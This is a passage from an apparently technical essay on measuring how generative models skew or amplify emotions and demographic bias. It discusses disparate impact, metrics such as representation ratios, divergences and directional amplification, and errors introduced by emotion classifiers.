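Half of the ratios for religion are below 0.80, but none of these three models had a ratio below 0.80 in any comparison between genders. The religious results rest on only 104 sentences per faith, spread over four emotions, so a ratio of 0.455 could come from counts as small as 5 and 11. The employment guidelines advise caution when numbers are this small.

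A classifier with the bias Kadan and colleagues found would detect unequal emotions even in text that expressed them equally. This is a good reason to hide names from the classifier when measuring a generator, as Dhamala and colleagues did. Kadan and colleagues' results can't show that a generator writes about Muslims with less joy.

Researchers can also specify an emotion in the prompt and record the demographics of the faces generated. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked eight image generators for "a photorealistic portrait of a person" with one of six emotions or none, producing 56,000 faces. When the prompt specified an angry person, the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. When it specified disgust, the share of white faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%. All four negative emotions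 made male faces more common, although people stereotypically associate fear and sadness with women.

A frown can make a face look older, so the classifier might have mistaken angry faces for older ones. Wei and colleagues tested the classifier on faces whose age they had specified in the prompt, and its errors were too small to explain the shift. The demographic effect of emotion words therefore seems real.

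Wei and colleagues say that standard fairness criteria for classifiers don't apply to generators. This is right for their experiment, because the prompts named no group whose rate of anger could go into the disparate impact ratio. The share of angry faces that are middle-aged is not the same as the share of middle-aged faces that are angry. But the claim seems too strong in general, because the ratio is easy to calculate for generated text when the prompt names the group, as in BOLD. The difficulty there is deciding what the ratio means.

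### The argument that a skew is a disparate impact

The case for applying the term to a generator that underproduces some emotions has five premises:

1. The generator produces some emotions less often than a suitable reference distribution contains them.
2. The procedure that causes this is neutral on its face.
3. The missing emotions matter more to some groups of people than to others.
4. Those people are worse off as a result.
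5. No legitimate purpose requires the shortage, or another method would serve that purpose with less of it.

Whether the first premise is true varies by model and has to be measured. The second holds for a program that only learns word frequencies and picks likely words. It is doubtful for a chatbot whose developer rewarded a positive tone during training, because that developer chose an emotion on purpose. The choice may still be neutral between groups of people, which is the kind of neutrality the law considers.

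The third and fourth premises are the weak point, because emotions have no rights. A shortage of sadness does not in itself wrong anyone, and a recipe generator that never expresses disgust is working well. I think this objection rules out treating emotion categories themselves as the victims of a disparate impact. The ratio between two emotions can still describe a skew, but a critic who claims unfairness needs evidence about people, such as the comparison missing from the disability study.

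Another objection is that even a perfectly faithful model would fail an 80% test. Suppose 60 of 100 training texts are joyful and 10 are sad. A faithful model would keep that ratio, producing sad texts only 17% as often as joyful ones. To pass the test, it would have to produce at least 48 sad texts for every 60 joyful ones, which almost nobody wants.

The objection also applies to demographic groups. In a sample of the web corpus C4, Kadan and colleagues found that joy made up 68% of the emotion words in sentences that mentioned Christians and 44% in sentences that mentioned Muslims. A model that reproduced these shares exactly would have a disparate impact ratio of 0.65.

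A defender of the disparate impact test can answer that it is supposed to work this way. Many of the Black applicants in Griggs had attended segregated and inferior schools, and Duke Power's employment tests accurately reflected the effects of that schooling, but this did not excuse the company. If the question is how a system affects people, it doesn't matter whether the system created an inequality or passed it on.

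I think the answer works, but only for demographic groups, and only if it makes no claim about amplification. Neither passing nor failing the 80% test shows whether the model made anything worse. Dhamala and colleagues also measured *regard*, meaning how favourably a text portrays the person in it. In Wikipedia's sentences, 7.4% of the texts about men and 5.8% of those about women showed negative regard, a ratio of 0.78. For GPT-2 the figures were 27.9% and 33.0%, a ratio of 0.85. GPT-2 passes the test and Wikipedia fails it, although GPT-2's texts showed negative regard about four times as often for men and nearly six times as often for women. Detecting amplification requires comparing the output's ratio with that of the reference distribution.

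One objection to the fifth premise is that users may want a positive tone. This is a version of the business necessity defence, and there is evidence that people like warm replies. As in employment law, though, the defence has to fit the purpose. Cheerfulness helps a program that answers questions about parcel deliveries, but it makes useless one that simulates survey answers from people with depression to learn how they feel.

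Average preferences can also hide the people affected. If 90 of 100 users prefer an upbeat reply, the other ten may be the ones with bad news to write about. There would often be a less restrictive alternative, such as a model that writes cheerfully by default but writes convincing grief when asked. The disparate impact argument is therefore fairly strong when a model writes for or about particular people, but weak as a complaint about its overall tone.

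### Disparate impact as unequal usefulness

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, define the term in a way that avoids the problem of the faithful model. They study programs that generate artificial records to replace confidential ones, such as census data. For each group $k$, let $\ell_k$ be the usefulness that is lost by replacing the real records with generated ones. The generator has no disparate impact if

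$$|\ell_k - \ell_s| \le \tau$$

for every pair of groups $k$ and $s$, where $\tau$ is the largest difference the user is willing to tolerate. The groups can have very different records. What has to be equal is the damage that the generator does to them. A perfectly faithful generator does no damage to any group and so has no disparate impact, apart from chance variation.

One study measured damage partly by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares. It equals the proportion of records that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. The study tested several generators on nearly 490,000 US survey records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. Without privacy protection, AIM, one of the most accurate generators, had an average distance of 3.17 points for white men and 12.03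 for Black men. Training a separate model for each group reduced these to 1.55 and 2.98. The disparity arose partly because AIM had fitted its single model's structure to the majority.

Andrey and colleagues worked with tables of categories, but their definition is easy to apply to text. In the disability study, GPT-4o-mini's mix of positive and negative posts is about 53 points away from the real one. If the distance for people without disabilities were 20 points, the disparity would be 33 points, far above a tolerance of 10. If both distances were 53 points, the model would misrepresent both groups badly but have no disparate impact. Because the definition only compares the two distances, a low disparity doesn't show that the output is accurate.

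Andrey and colleagues' definition also assumes that the real data is sound. A generator that reproduced C4's lack of joy around Muslims would satisfy the definition perfectly but fail the 80% test. I would prefer their definition for questions about amplification, since it compares the output with the data. The older ratio is more informative when the question is whether a system should repeat an inequality in its data at all.

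Researchers already use "disparate impact" for unequal rates of favourable decisions between demographic groups and for unequal usefulness of generated records. Kadan and colleagues apply the 0.80 threshold to emotion labels, but they call their measure *demographic parity* and the result *affective bias*. Dhamala and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Bombieri and colleagues describe their findings as bias or misrepresentation. Calling a shortage of sadness a disparate impact on sadness, or on the people who have most to be sad about, extends the term beyond those two uses.

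## Metrics for skew and for its amplification

Suppose that 62% of a model's training texts are positive, 26% are negative and the other 12% are neutral or mixed. The model's output is 82% positive, 15% negative and 3% other. The majority has clearly grown, but there are many ways to put a number on this, and some of them give the same number for very different outputs. Two more invented outputs help to show which ones do:

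| | Positive | Negative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Amplified output | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Reduced output | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| Swapped output | 26% | 62% | 12% |

A faithful output would have the same share of each label as the training data. In the formulas, $p_e$ is the share of label $e$ in the training data and $q_e$ is its share in the output. The labels here stand for valence, but the formulas work equally well with labels for joy, anger and fear.

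### Skew in a single collection

The simplest measure of skew is the *minority-to-majority ratio*, the share of a less common label divided by the share of the most common one. The training data has 42 negative texts for every 100 positive ones (0.26/0.62 = 0.42), while the amplified output has only 18 (0.15/0.82 = 0.18). The ratio leaves out neutral texts, so it would stay the same if they disappeared and the shares of the other two labels grew in proportion.

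If we applied the four-fifths rule to this ratio, the amplified output (0.18) would fail, but so would a faithful output (0.42).

*Entropy* takes every label into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_e p_e \log_2 p_e$$

Entropy is 0 bits if all texts have the same label and is highest when the labels have equal shares, which gives 1.58 bits for three labels. The training data has an entropy of 0.428 + 0.505 + 0.367 = 1.30 bits and the amplified output has 0.80 bits, so the output is less varied.

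But entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which label has which share. The swapped output, where most texts are negative, has the same entropy as the training data, 1.30 bits, so a researcher who reported only entropy would call this model faithful. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which Tan and colleagues used for generated faces, has the same weakness because it equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy.

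### Changes in each emotion's share

Comparing the two collections label by label avoids this problem. The difference $q_e - p_e$ is +20 percentage points for positive texts, −11 for negative texts and −9 for the rest. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same subtraction to find which emotions language models assign more often than human annotators do. The swapped output gives −36 points for positive texts, which clearly distinguishes it from a faithful output.

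Differences in points understate what happens to rare labels. The "other" texts lost fewer points than the negative ones, but they lost three quarters of their share, while the negative texts lost less than half. The *representation ratio* shows this:

$$R_e = \frac{q_e}{p_e}$$

The ratio of a label's share of the generated texts to its share of the training data is 1.32 for positive texts, 0.58 for negative texts and 0.25 for the rest. A ratio of 1 means no change. The maximum possible ratio depends on the label's share of the training data. Positive texts start at 62%, so their ratio can't exceed 1/0.62 = 1.61, whereas a label that starts at 12% could reach 8.3. A ratio of 1.32 is therefore a large increase for a majority emotion but an unremarkable one for a rare emotion.

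*Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) divides a category's share of a group's choices by the category's share of all items. It defines *bias disparity* as the relative change in this figure from people's choices to the system's recommendations. The category's share of all items cancels out, so bias disparity equals the representation ratio minus 1. In the worked example, it would be 0.32, −0.42 and −0.75.

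One test of the measure used film ratings by 1,259 people and a program that recommends what similar users liked. Men's figure for romance fell from 0.58 in the ratings to 0.28 in the recommendations, so the program exaggerated their existing lack of interest. Women's figure for romance fell from 1.03 to 0.85 and their figure for action films rose from 0.97 to 1.14, so the program turned their slight preference for romance into a preference for action films.

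*Crank up the volume* (2019) interprets a positive bias disparity as amplification of a category and a negative one as dampening. A positive value for an emotion doesn't necessarily mean that the model has amplified the majority emotion. If the share of sadness rises from 10% to 15%, its bias disparity is +0.5, but the emotions in the collection have become more evenly distributed.

### The relative representation ratio

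To find out whether an emotion lost ground to the majority, we can divide its representation ratio by that of the majority emotion $m$:

$$\frac{R_e}{R_m} = \frac{q_e/p_e}{q_m/p_m} = \frac{q_e/q_m}{p_e/p_m}$$

For negative texts this *relative representation ratio* is 0.577/1.323 = 0.44. As the last form of the equation shows, this means the output has 18 negative texts per 100 positive ones, which is 44% of the 42 per 100 in the training data. For the "other" texts the ratio is 0.19.

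A faithful output scores 1 for every label, however uneven the training data, so it passes an 80% test that it would fail if the test were applied to the minority-to-majority ratio. The amplified output fails both tests. The swapped output scores 5.7 for negative texts, which shows the reversal.

The relative representation ratio was constructed for this purpose and is not an established metric. It combines the published ratio of shares with the four-fifths rule's comparison of one group's rate with another's. The rule's 80% cut-off has no particular statistical justification, so publishing the ratio itself is better than publishing a pass or a fail.

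An advantage of the ratio for emotional text is that it stays the same whether or not neutral texts are counted, because removing them changes the negative and positive shares by the same factor. For the same reason, it can't detect flattening. If joy falls from 50 to 40 texts in 100 and sadness from 20 to 16, the relative representation ratio of sadness is exactly 1, even though a fifth of the emotional texts have become neutral.

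### Distances between whole distributions

With 28 labels, a separate figure for each one becomes hard to read. A distance sums up the whole change in one number. The total variation distance, familiar from the comparison of synthetic records, is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e |q_e - p_e| = \frac{0.20 + 0.11 + 0.09}{2} = 0.20$$

This means that one text in five would have to change its label for the output to match the training data. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the label set, since merging labels can lower the distance but can't raise it. If we merged "positive" and "other" into "not negative", it would drop to 0.11.

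The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the output from the training data gives more weight to changes that are large in proportion:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_e q_e \log_2 \frac{q_e}{p_e} = 0.331 - 0.119 - 0.060 = 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a published value is ambiguous unless the paper states the direction. The reverse divergence, of the training data from the output, is 0.20 bits here, and it becomes infinite if the model stops producing one of the labels.

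Entire categories do vanish in practice. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) examined programs that generate synthetic records while protecting the privacy of the people in the original data. One of these programs, PATE-GAN, failed to learn an entire class when the ratio between the classes was 0.1. It generally widened the gap between large and small classes, while another program, PrivBayes, narrowed it. The paper's term for such changes in class size is "disparate impact". This usage is a closer precedent for a shrinking emotion category than the term's application to hiring or to the usefulness of records.

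The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* solves the problem of infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$JSD(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. The amplified output scores 0.04, which is harder to interpret than a proportion such as "one text in five". Some software instead reports the square root, 0.20, which is called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

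Here are the results for all three outputs:

| Metric | Faithful | Amplified | Reduced | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Negative-to-positive ratio | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 2.38 |
| Change in positive share (points) | 0 | +20 | −20 | −36 |
| Relative representation ratio, negative | 1 | 0.44 | 2.10 | 5.69 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
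| Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

None of the three distances shows the direction of a shift. The total variation distance is 0.20 whether the model made the texts much more positive or much less positive, and the two divergences are nearly the same in both cases. A distance alone is therefore never evidence of amplification. The change in the majority's share gives the direction of the shift, and the distance gives its size.

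A distance also needs a baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured how far a group of language models differed from human annotators in labelling speakers' solidarity with migrants. With detailed labels, the total variation distance was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of human annotators and well below the 0.75 for randomised labels. With broader labels, the models' distance fell to 0.32 and the humans' to 0.19, so the models' disadvantage was clearer. For a generator, the distance between two random halves of the same training data can provide a similar baseline.

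### Amplification of a link between two labels

The best-known amplification metric comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that look at a photograph and name the activity and the gender of the person doing it. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, the bias score is the share of the activity's images that show that gender:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

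Here $c(o,g)$ is the number of images with both labels. Women appeared in about 66% of the training images of cooking, but the model named a woman in 84% of the new images that it labelled as cooking. The bias score rose by 0.18. (The same result also appears as a rise from 33% to 68%, which is the gap between women's and men's shares.)

The overall metric averages such changes, but it counts only the pairs in which the gender has more than an equal share in the training data:

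$$A = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\ \sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left[\tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right]$$

In this formula, $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the model's labels, $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ is the number of genders. The average amplification across 212 activities was 0.050. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the strongest skews tended to grow most, with an average of 0.072 for activities whose training score was above 0.7 for one gender.

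The metric carries over to emotions if we replace activities with topics and genders with emotion labels. The worked example has a single topic, and only "positive" exceeds an equal share of one third, so the metric is 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20, the same as the difference in majority share. The swapped output scores −0.36, which would count as a strong reduction of bias in Zhao and colleagues' terms, although the output is as lopsided as the training data.

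*How far can bias go?* (2024) adapted the approach to OLMo, a language model with public training data. The paper averages the change in women's share across occupations and interprets a positive result as amplification. The formula doesn't account for which gender was in the majority. An occupation that moved from 20% to 30% women would count as amplification even though it became more balanced, and equal shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

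### What the directional version repairs

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) identified three faults in Zhao and colleagues' metric and reproduced two of them using the original predictions.

One problem is that the metric ignores how common each group is overall. In the photographs that Zhao and colleagues used for objects, men make up about 71% of the people but appear in only 56% of the images with ovens, so they are underrepresented beside ovens. The metric still classes ovens as a male object because 56% is more than half. When the model linked ovens with women even more strongly, the measured bias fell by 0.10 instead of rising.

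Another fault is that the metric counts only associations above an equal share, which matters more with three or more groups. Wang and Russakovsky's counterexample can be adapted to emotion. Suppose that 40 of 50 training texts about birthdays are joyful, as are 10 of 50 about complaints and 20 of 30 about restaurants. Birthdays account for 40 of the 70 joyful texts and are the only topic above the equal share of one third. Suppose a model then makes every restaurant text joyful and no complaint joyful, but leaves the birthday figure unchanged. Birthdays still account for 40 of 70 joyful texts, so the metric is 0, although the model has exaggerated how often restaurant texts are joyful and how rarely complaints are.

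The third fault is that the metric doesn't separate two directions of amplification. Men's share of the images labelled with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. Either the presence of men made the model more likely to predict a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard made it more likely to predict a man. Wang and Russakovsky found that, in images of men, the model predicted keyboards less often than they occurred. In images with keyboards, it predicted a man 78% of the time instead of 70%, so the problem lay in how it recognised gender.

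Their directional metric calculates the two effects separately. The version for the effect of a topic $k$ on an emotion $e$ would be

$$B = \frac{1}{|K||E|}\sum_{k,e} s_{ke}\left[q(e \mid k) - p(e \mid k)\right]$$

where $|K|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of topics and emotions, $q(e \mid k)$ is the emotion's share in the output on that topic, and $p(e \mid k)$ is its share in the training data on it. The sign $s_{ke}$ is +1 if the emotion is more common in that topic than in the training data as a whole, and −1 otherwise. For the birthday example, this gives 0.18 instead of 0.

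The directional metric still answers a different question from the one about an overall skew. Suppose the training data and the amplified output both consist half of reviews and half of comments on the news:

| | Positive in training | Positive in output |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 40 of 50 (80%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| News comments | 22 of 50 (44%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Both together | 62% | 82% |

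Reviews are more positive than average, so their increase of 0.14 counts as amplification, while news comments are less positive than average, so their increase of 0.26 counts as negative amplification. For the positive label, the metric is (0.14 − 0.26)/2 = −0.06. It is negative because the model made the topics more alike, even though it made both more positive. Directional amplification suits claims such as "the model exaggerates how angry political texts are". The difference in majority share is better for claims about a general positive shift.

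Wang and Russakovsky also showed that measured amplification can depend heavily on the threshold for assigning a label. Zhao and colleagues' object model labelled 75.6% of people as men, compared with 71.2% in the data. Adjusting the threshold for that label so that the rates matched reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the effect in that experiment therefore came from a setting that can be changed without retraining the model.

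Text generation adds another difficulty, because a sentence such as "The [blank] went on a walk" has no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in gaps in sentences about occupations and compared its choice of pronouns with several references. For the same set of answers, the amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against English Wikipedia and −0.125 against US employment statistics.

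### Skews that the labels leave out

Counting labels can miss a skew in unlabelled features. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, imagine a set of cooking photographs with equal numbers of women and men, in which most of the women but few of the men wear hairnets. If nobody labelled the hairnets, the set looks balanced, but a model can still learn to predict gender from them. Similarly, a training set could contain as many joyful texts about women as about men but describe the women's joy in warmer language.

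A different family of metrics uses a classifier as a detector. If a program can guess whom a text describes after all the explicit clues have gone, the wording must differ between groups. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, built such a metric, called LIC, for programs that write captions for photographs. It has four steps:

1. Replace words that reveal gender, such as "woman" or "his", with a blank marker.
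2. Replace words in the human captions that the program never uses, since people's richer vocabulary would otherwise give the classifier extra clues.
3. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the generated ones.
4. Score each correct guess by the classifier's confidence and each wrong guess as 0, then subtract the average for human captions from the average for generated ones.

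Blind guessing scores 25 on this scale, because the classifier is right half the time with a confidence of one half. For OSCAR, the most accurate of the nine captioning programs, the generated captions scored 48.5 and the human captions 39.3. The generated captions were therefore 23.5 points above blind guessing. The human captions already contained 14.3 points of that skew, and OSCAR added the other 9.2.

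All nine programs had a positive LIC in the main test, from 3.7 to 11.8. The program with the highest score had an extra training step meant to reduce gender bias. The step lowered the rate of wrongly named genders from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, apparently because the program added more stereotyped details after naming a gender. Other metrics ranked the programs differently. One program had the lowest amplification by Zhao and colleagues' formula but the highest in one direction of Wang and Russakovsky's.

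The LIC values also depend on the language model inside the classifier. With a different one, the lowest LIC fell from 3.7 to −0.8. There is therefore good evidence that most of the nine captioning programs amplify gender bias, but not for the weakest case.

*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) tested whether such metrics respond to skewed wording. The captions it used mentioned men and women equally often with the same objects but with different verbs, such as "lying" or "sitting" on a bed. As the imbalance in verbs increased from 30:20 to 45:5, two metrics that use only the labels stayed at 0.50, meaning no bias. The paper's own classifier score rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89. LIC's score for the human captions fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and then rose to 0.72, so it detected some bias but did not track its strength.

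These classifier metrics could, for example, show whether a model describes men's and women's grief in different words, but they can't measure a general shift in emotion. If a model made every caption joyful, a classifier might predict gender less accurately, and LIC could fall. The metrics also require labels for who and what each picture shows. Nair and colleagues excluded ArtEmis, a collection of captions about the feelings that artworks evoke, because it lacks these labels.

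### Sentiment as a matter of degree

All the metrics so far put a mildly pleased text and an ecstatic one in the same category. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2019) instead uses a classifier to score each text's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), then compares the scores when one word in the prompt is changed. GPT-2 tended to write more positive continuations for "My friend is a baker, and we..." than for the same prompt about an accountant.

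One way to compare the two sets is to count the texts that score above a cut-off, but the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose half of the baker texts score 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of the accountant texts score 0 and half 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, both sets are 50% positive, although the baker texts are all close to neutral and the accountant texts are all either very negative or very positive.

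Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the difference over every possible cut-off $\tau$:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|P(S_1 > \tau) - P(S_2 > \tau)\right| d\tau$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores of texts from the two prompts. This is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the average distance that the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. It is 0.4 in the bland-and-extreme example, and it was 0.13 between GPT-2's 1,000 continuations about a baker and its 1,000 about an accountant.

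They combined these distances into two fairness scores. *Individual fairness* averages the distance between prompts that differ only in the occupation, name or country. *Group fairness* averages the distance between each group's texts and all the texts together. Lower scores are better on both. The tests used ten sentence openings for each attribute, with 29 occupations, 10 countries and 34 first names.

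Huang and colleagues used three classifiers to check that the scores didn't just reflect one classifier's bias. One only counted positive and negative opinion words, so it had no learned associations with particular occupations. On 100 sentences, the classifiers' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.67 and 0.79. When people scored 50 continuations about a designer and 50 about an accountant, the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.33, which confirms that readers could see the difference.

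The fairness scores measure inequality between prompts, whatever its origin. If the training data describes bakers more warmly than accountants, a faithful model will have a positive score. A model can get a perfect score by being extremely positive about every occupation, or by ignoring the occupation. To check for the latter, Huang and colleagues measured the share of continuations that stayed relevant to the prompt. In one of their models, the strongest correction lowered that share from 17.9% to 5.9%.

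The same distance can compare output with training data. If we score negative texts 0, other texts 0.5 and positive texts 1 in the worked example, the distance between the training data and the amplified output is 0.155. Turning a negative text into a positive one counts twice as much as turning a neutral one positive, which makes sense for valence. But anger, fear and sadness have no natural order, so we would first have to decide how far apart each pair of emotions is.

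### Uninvited emotions and badly written ones

Each emotion's share of the outputs can match its share of the prompts even when a model gets every request wrong. If half of the prompts ask for a happy story and half for a sad one, and the model always writes the opposite, the output is still half happy and half sad. Mehta and Buntain therefore paired each generated image with its prompt and calculated two rates for every emotion. The *true-positive rate* is how often the emotion appears in the image when the prompt contains it, and the *false-positive rate* is how often it appears when the prompt does not.

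Suppose 10 of 100 prompts are fearful, and a model makes fearful images from 8 of these and from 27 of the other 90. Its true-positive rate for fear is 80% and its false-positive rate is 30%. The high true-positive rate alone doesn't establish that the model handles fear accurately, because it leaves out the fearful images made from other prompts. Mehta and Buntain call a model biased towards an emotion if both rates are higher for that emotion than for others, and they found that image generators were biased towards fear by this definition.

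A model may also match the training data's rate of an emotion but express that emotion poorly. Suppose 26% of a model's texts are negative, as in the training data, but readers find only 45% of the negative texts convincing, compared with 90% of the positive ones. Any metric that compares only shares would show a perfect match, although the quality ratio of negative to positive texts is 0.5.

*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) measures this second kind of inequality in image generators. It compares the relative sizes of a majority and a minority class in the training data with the relative quality of the images generated for each. It scores quality by the inverse of the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Standard generators represented minority classes much worse than one would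 expect from the imbalance in the data.

Quality scores can't replace measuring each emotion's share of the output, because a model that writes one superb sad story in a thousand would still score well on quality. They are most informative when the shares look right. For example, forcing a model to write more sad texts might restore their share but produce only clichés, which only a separate quality score for each emotion would reveal.

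### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Suitable metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How uneven is one collection? | Entropy | Which emotion is the most common |
| How rare is an emotion beside the majority? | Minority-to-majority ratio | Whether the skew was inherited |
| Did the majority emotion gain share? | Difference in majority share | Heavy losses among rare emotions |
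| Which emotions lost the largest part of their share? | Representation ratio | How many texts were involved |
| Did an emotion lose ground to the majority? | Relative representation ratio | Flattening towards neutral |
| How much did the whole mix change? | Total variation distance, or Jensen–Shannon divergence | The direction of the change |
| Did the model exaggerate differences between topics? | Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric | A shift that all topics share |
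| Does the wording differ more between groups than in human text? | Hirota and colleagues' LIC | Which emotion changed |
| Do similar prompts lead to different sentiment? | Huang and colleagues' Wasserstein scores | A shift that all prompts share, and its origin |
| Does the model add emotions that the prompt lacks? | True-positive and false-positive rates | Whether the training data had the same skew |
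| Does the model write rare emotions worse? | Quality score for each emotion | How often each emotion appears |

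## Errors from classifiers, prompts and small samples

All of these metrics start from the share of texts with each emotion. Researchers usually estimate those shares by running a classifier on texts that a model wrote for a limited set of prompts. An apparent shift in emotion can therefore come from the classifier's mistakes, the choice of prompts or chance.

### How a classifier shrinks a real gap

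Suppose that 26% of human texts and 15% of a model's texts are truly negative. A classifier recognises 70% of the negative texts (its *detection rate*) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (its *false-positive rate*). It then labels these shares as negative:

- Human text: 0.70 × 26% + 0.05 × 74% = 21.9%
- Model text: 0.70 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 14.8%

If the error rates are the same for both sets, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Here that factor is 0.65, so a true gap of 11 percentage points appears as about 7. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which deals with AI-generated drug candidates, derives the general rule.

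The model's share barely changed because the missed texts and the false alarms almost cancelled out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors pull every measured share down or up towards a fixed point, which is 14.3% for this classifier. An emotion with a true share of 1% would be measured at 5.7%, and about seven in eight of the flagged texts would be false alarms.

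If we know the error rates, we can reverse the calculation. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the correction in this form:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The corrected share is (21.9 − 5)/(70 − 5) = 26% for the human texts and 15% for the model's texts. For very rare emotions, the corrected share can be negative, which is impossible for a real share. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate.

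### How a classifier creates a false gap

The correction fails if the classifier makes different errors on human and model text. Suppose that 26% of the texts in both sets are negative, but the classifier detects only 42.5% of the negative model texts, perhaps because they imply sadness without using sad words. The observed shares are then 21.9% for human text and 14.8% for model text, as in the first example, even though the true shares are equal. Correcting both sets with the error rates for human text widens this false gap from 7 to 11 percentage points. Only correcting each set with its own error rates gives the true share of 26% for both.

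Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this, though with the correctness of answers rather than emotions. One language model marked the biology answers of two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but its marks were 12.7 points lower. Correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The marking model could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with Qwen's.

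Emotion classifiers also transfer poorly between human and model text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six language models write tweets expressing ten emotions. A classifier trained on human text had an F1 score of 0.77 on human text but 0.18 on the models' tweets. One trained on the models' tweets had an F1 score of 0.77 on model text but 0.21 on human text.

These figures probably overstate the classifier's error. The prompts banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, which ordinary writers use. Alsadhan also treated the requested emotion as the correct label, so a tweet that failed to express it counted as the classifier's mistake. A classifier trained on both human and model text scored 0.71 on human text and 0.73 on model text, so it is a safer choice for comparing the two.

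### Emotions in men's writing

Error rates can also differ between groups of human writers. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag their own posts with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 writers who had stated their gender as male or female. The team preregistered its analysis of nine classifiers, including three word lists, and later added nine language models as an exploratory test.

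A *valence error* meant labelling a negative post as positive or the reverse. The nine classifiers made these errors significantly more often on men's posts in all 18 combinations of classifier and valence, and in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion. No combination showed a significantly higher error rate on women's posts. All the language models also made more errors on men's posts.

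Human annotators also make more errors on men's texts. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, they chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of their labels for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. Classifiers may have learned this weakness from human labels, or men may put less of what they feel into words, leaving less evidence in the text. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

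When a classifier detects emotion better in one group's writing than in another's, a difference in who wrote the texts can look like a difference in emotion. Suppose 30% of women's posts and 30% of men's posts express loneliness, and a classifier detects 60% of the women's and 50% of the men's. Ignoring false positives, it finds loneliness in 18% of women's posts and 15% of men's, so women seem 20% more likely to express it. Smirnov and colleagues calculated this false difference for every combination of classifier and mood, and it exceeded 10% in nearly half of them. The average was 24% for "excited" and 4% for "annoyed". If a model's training data came mostly from men, a classifier could miss much of the excitement in it, and a model that reproduced that excitement accurately could appear to exaggerate it.

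### Classifiers with a majority emotion of their own

A classifier trained on skewed labels tends to favour the most common one. Suppose three quarters of its training examples are joyful and the rest are sad, and the wording of a new text fits both emotions equally well. Joy is then the right guess three times out of four, so a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible will choose joy for every such text.

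Such a classifier might detect 90% of joyful texts but also label 30% of the others as joyful, the error rates Lee and colleagues use as an example. At these rates, it overestimates any share of joy below 75%. If half of the texts are joyful, it labels 60% of them all as joyful. A researcher who used people's labels for the training data and this classifier for the output would conclude that a model had amplified joy by ten points, even if it had reproduced the 50% share exactly. Using the classifier on both sets removes this false gap if its error rates are the same for both, but a real increase from 50% to 60% would then appear as only six points.

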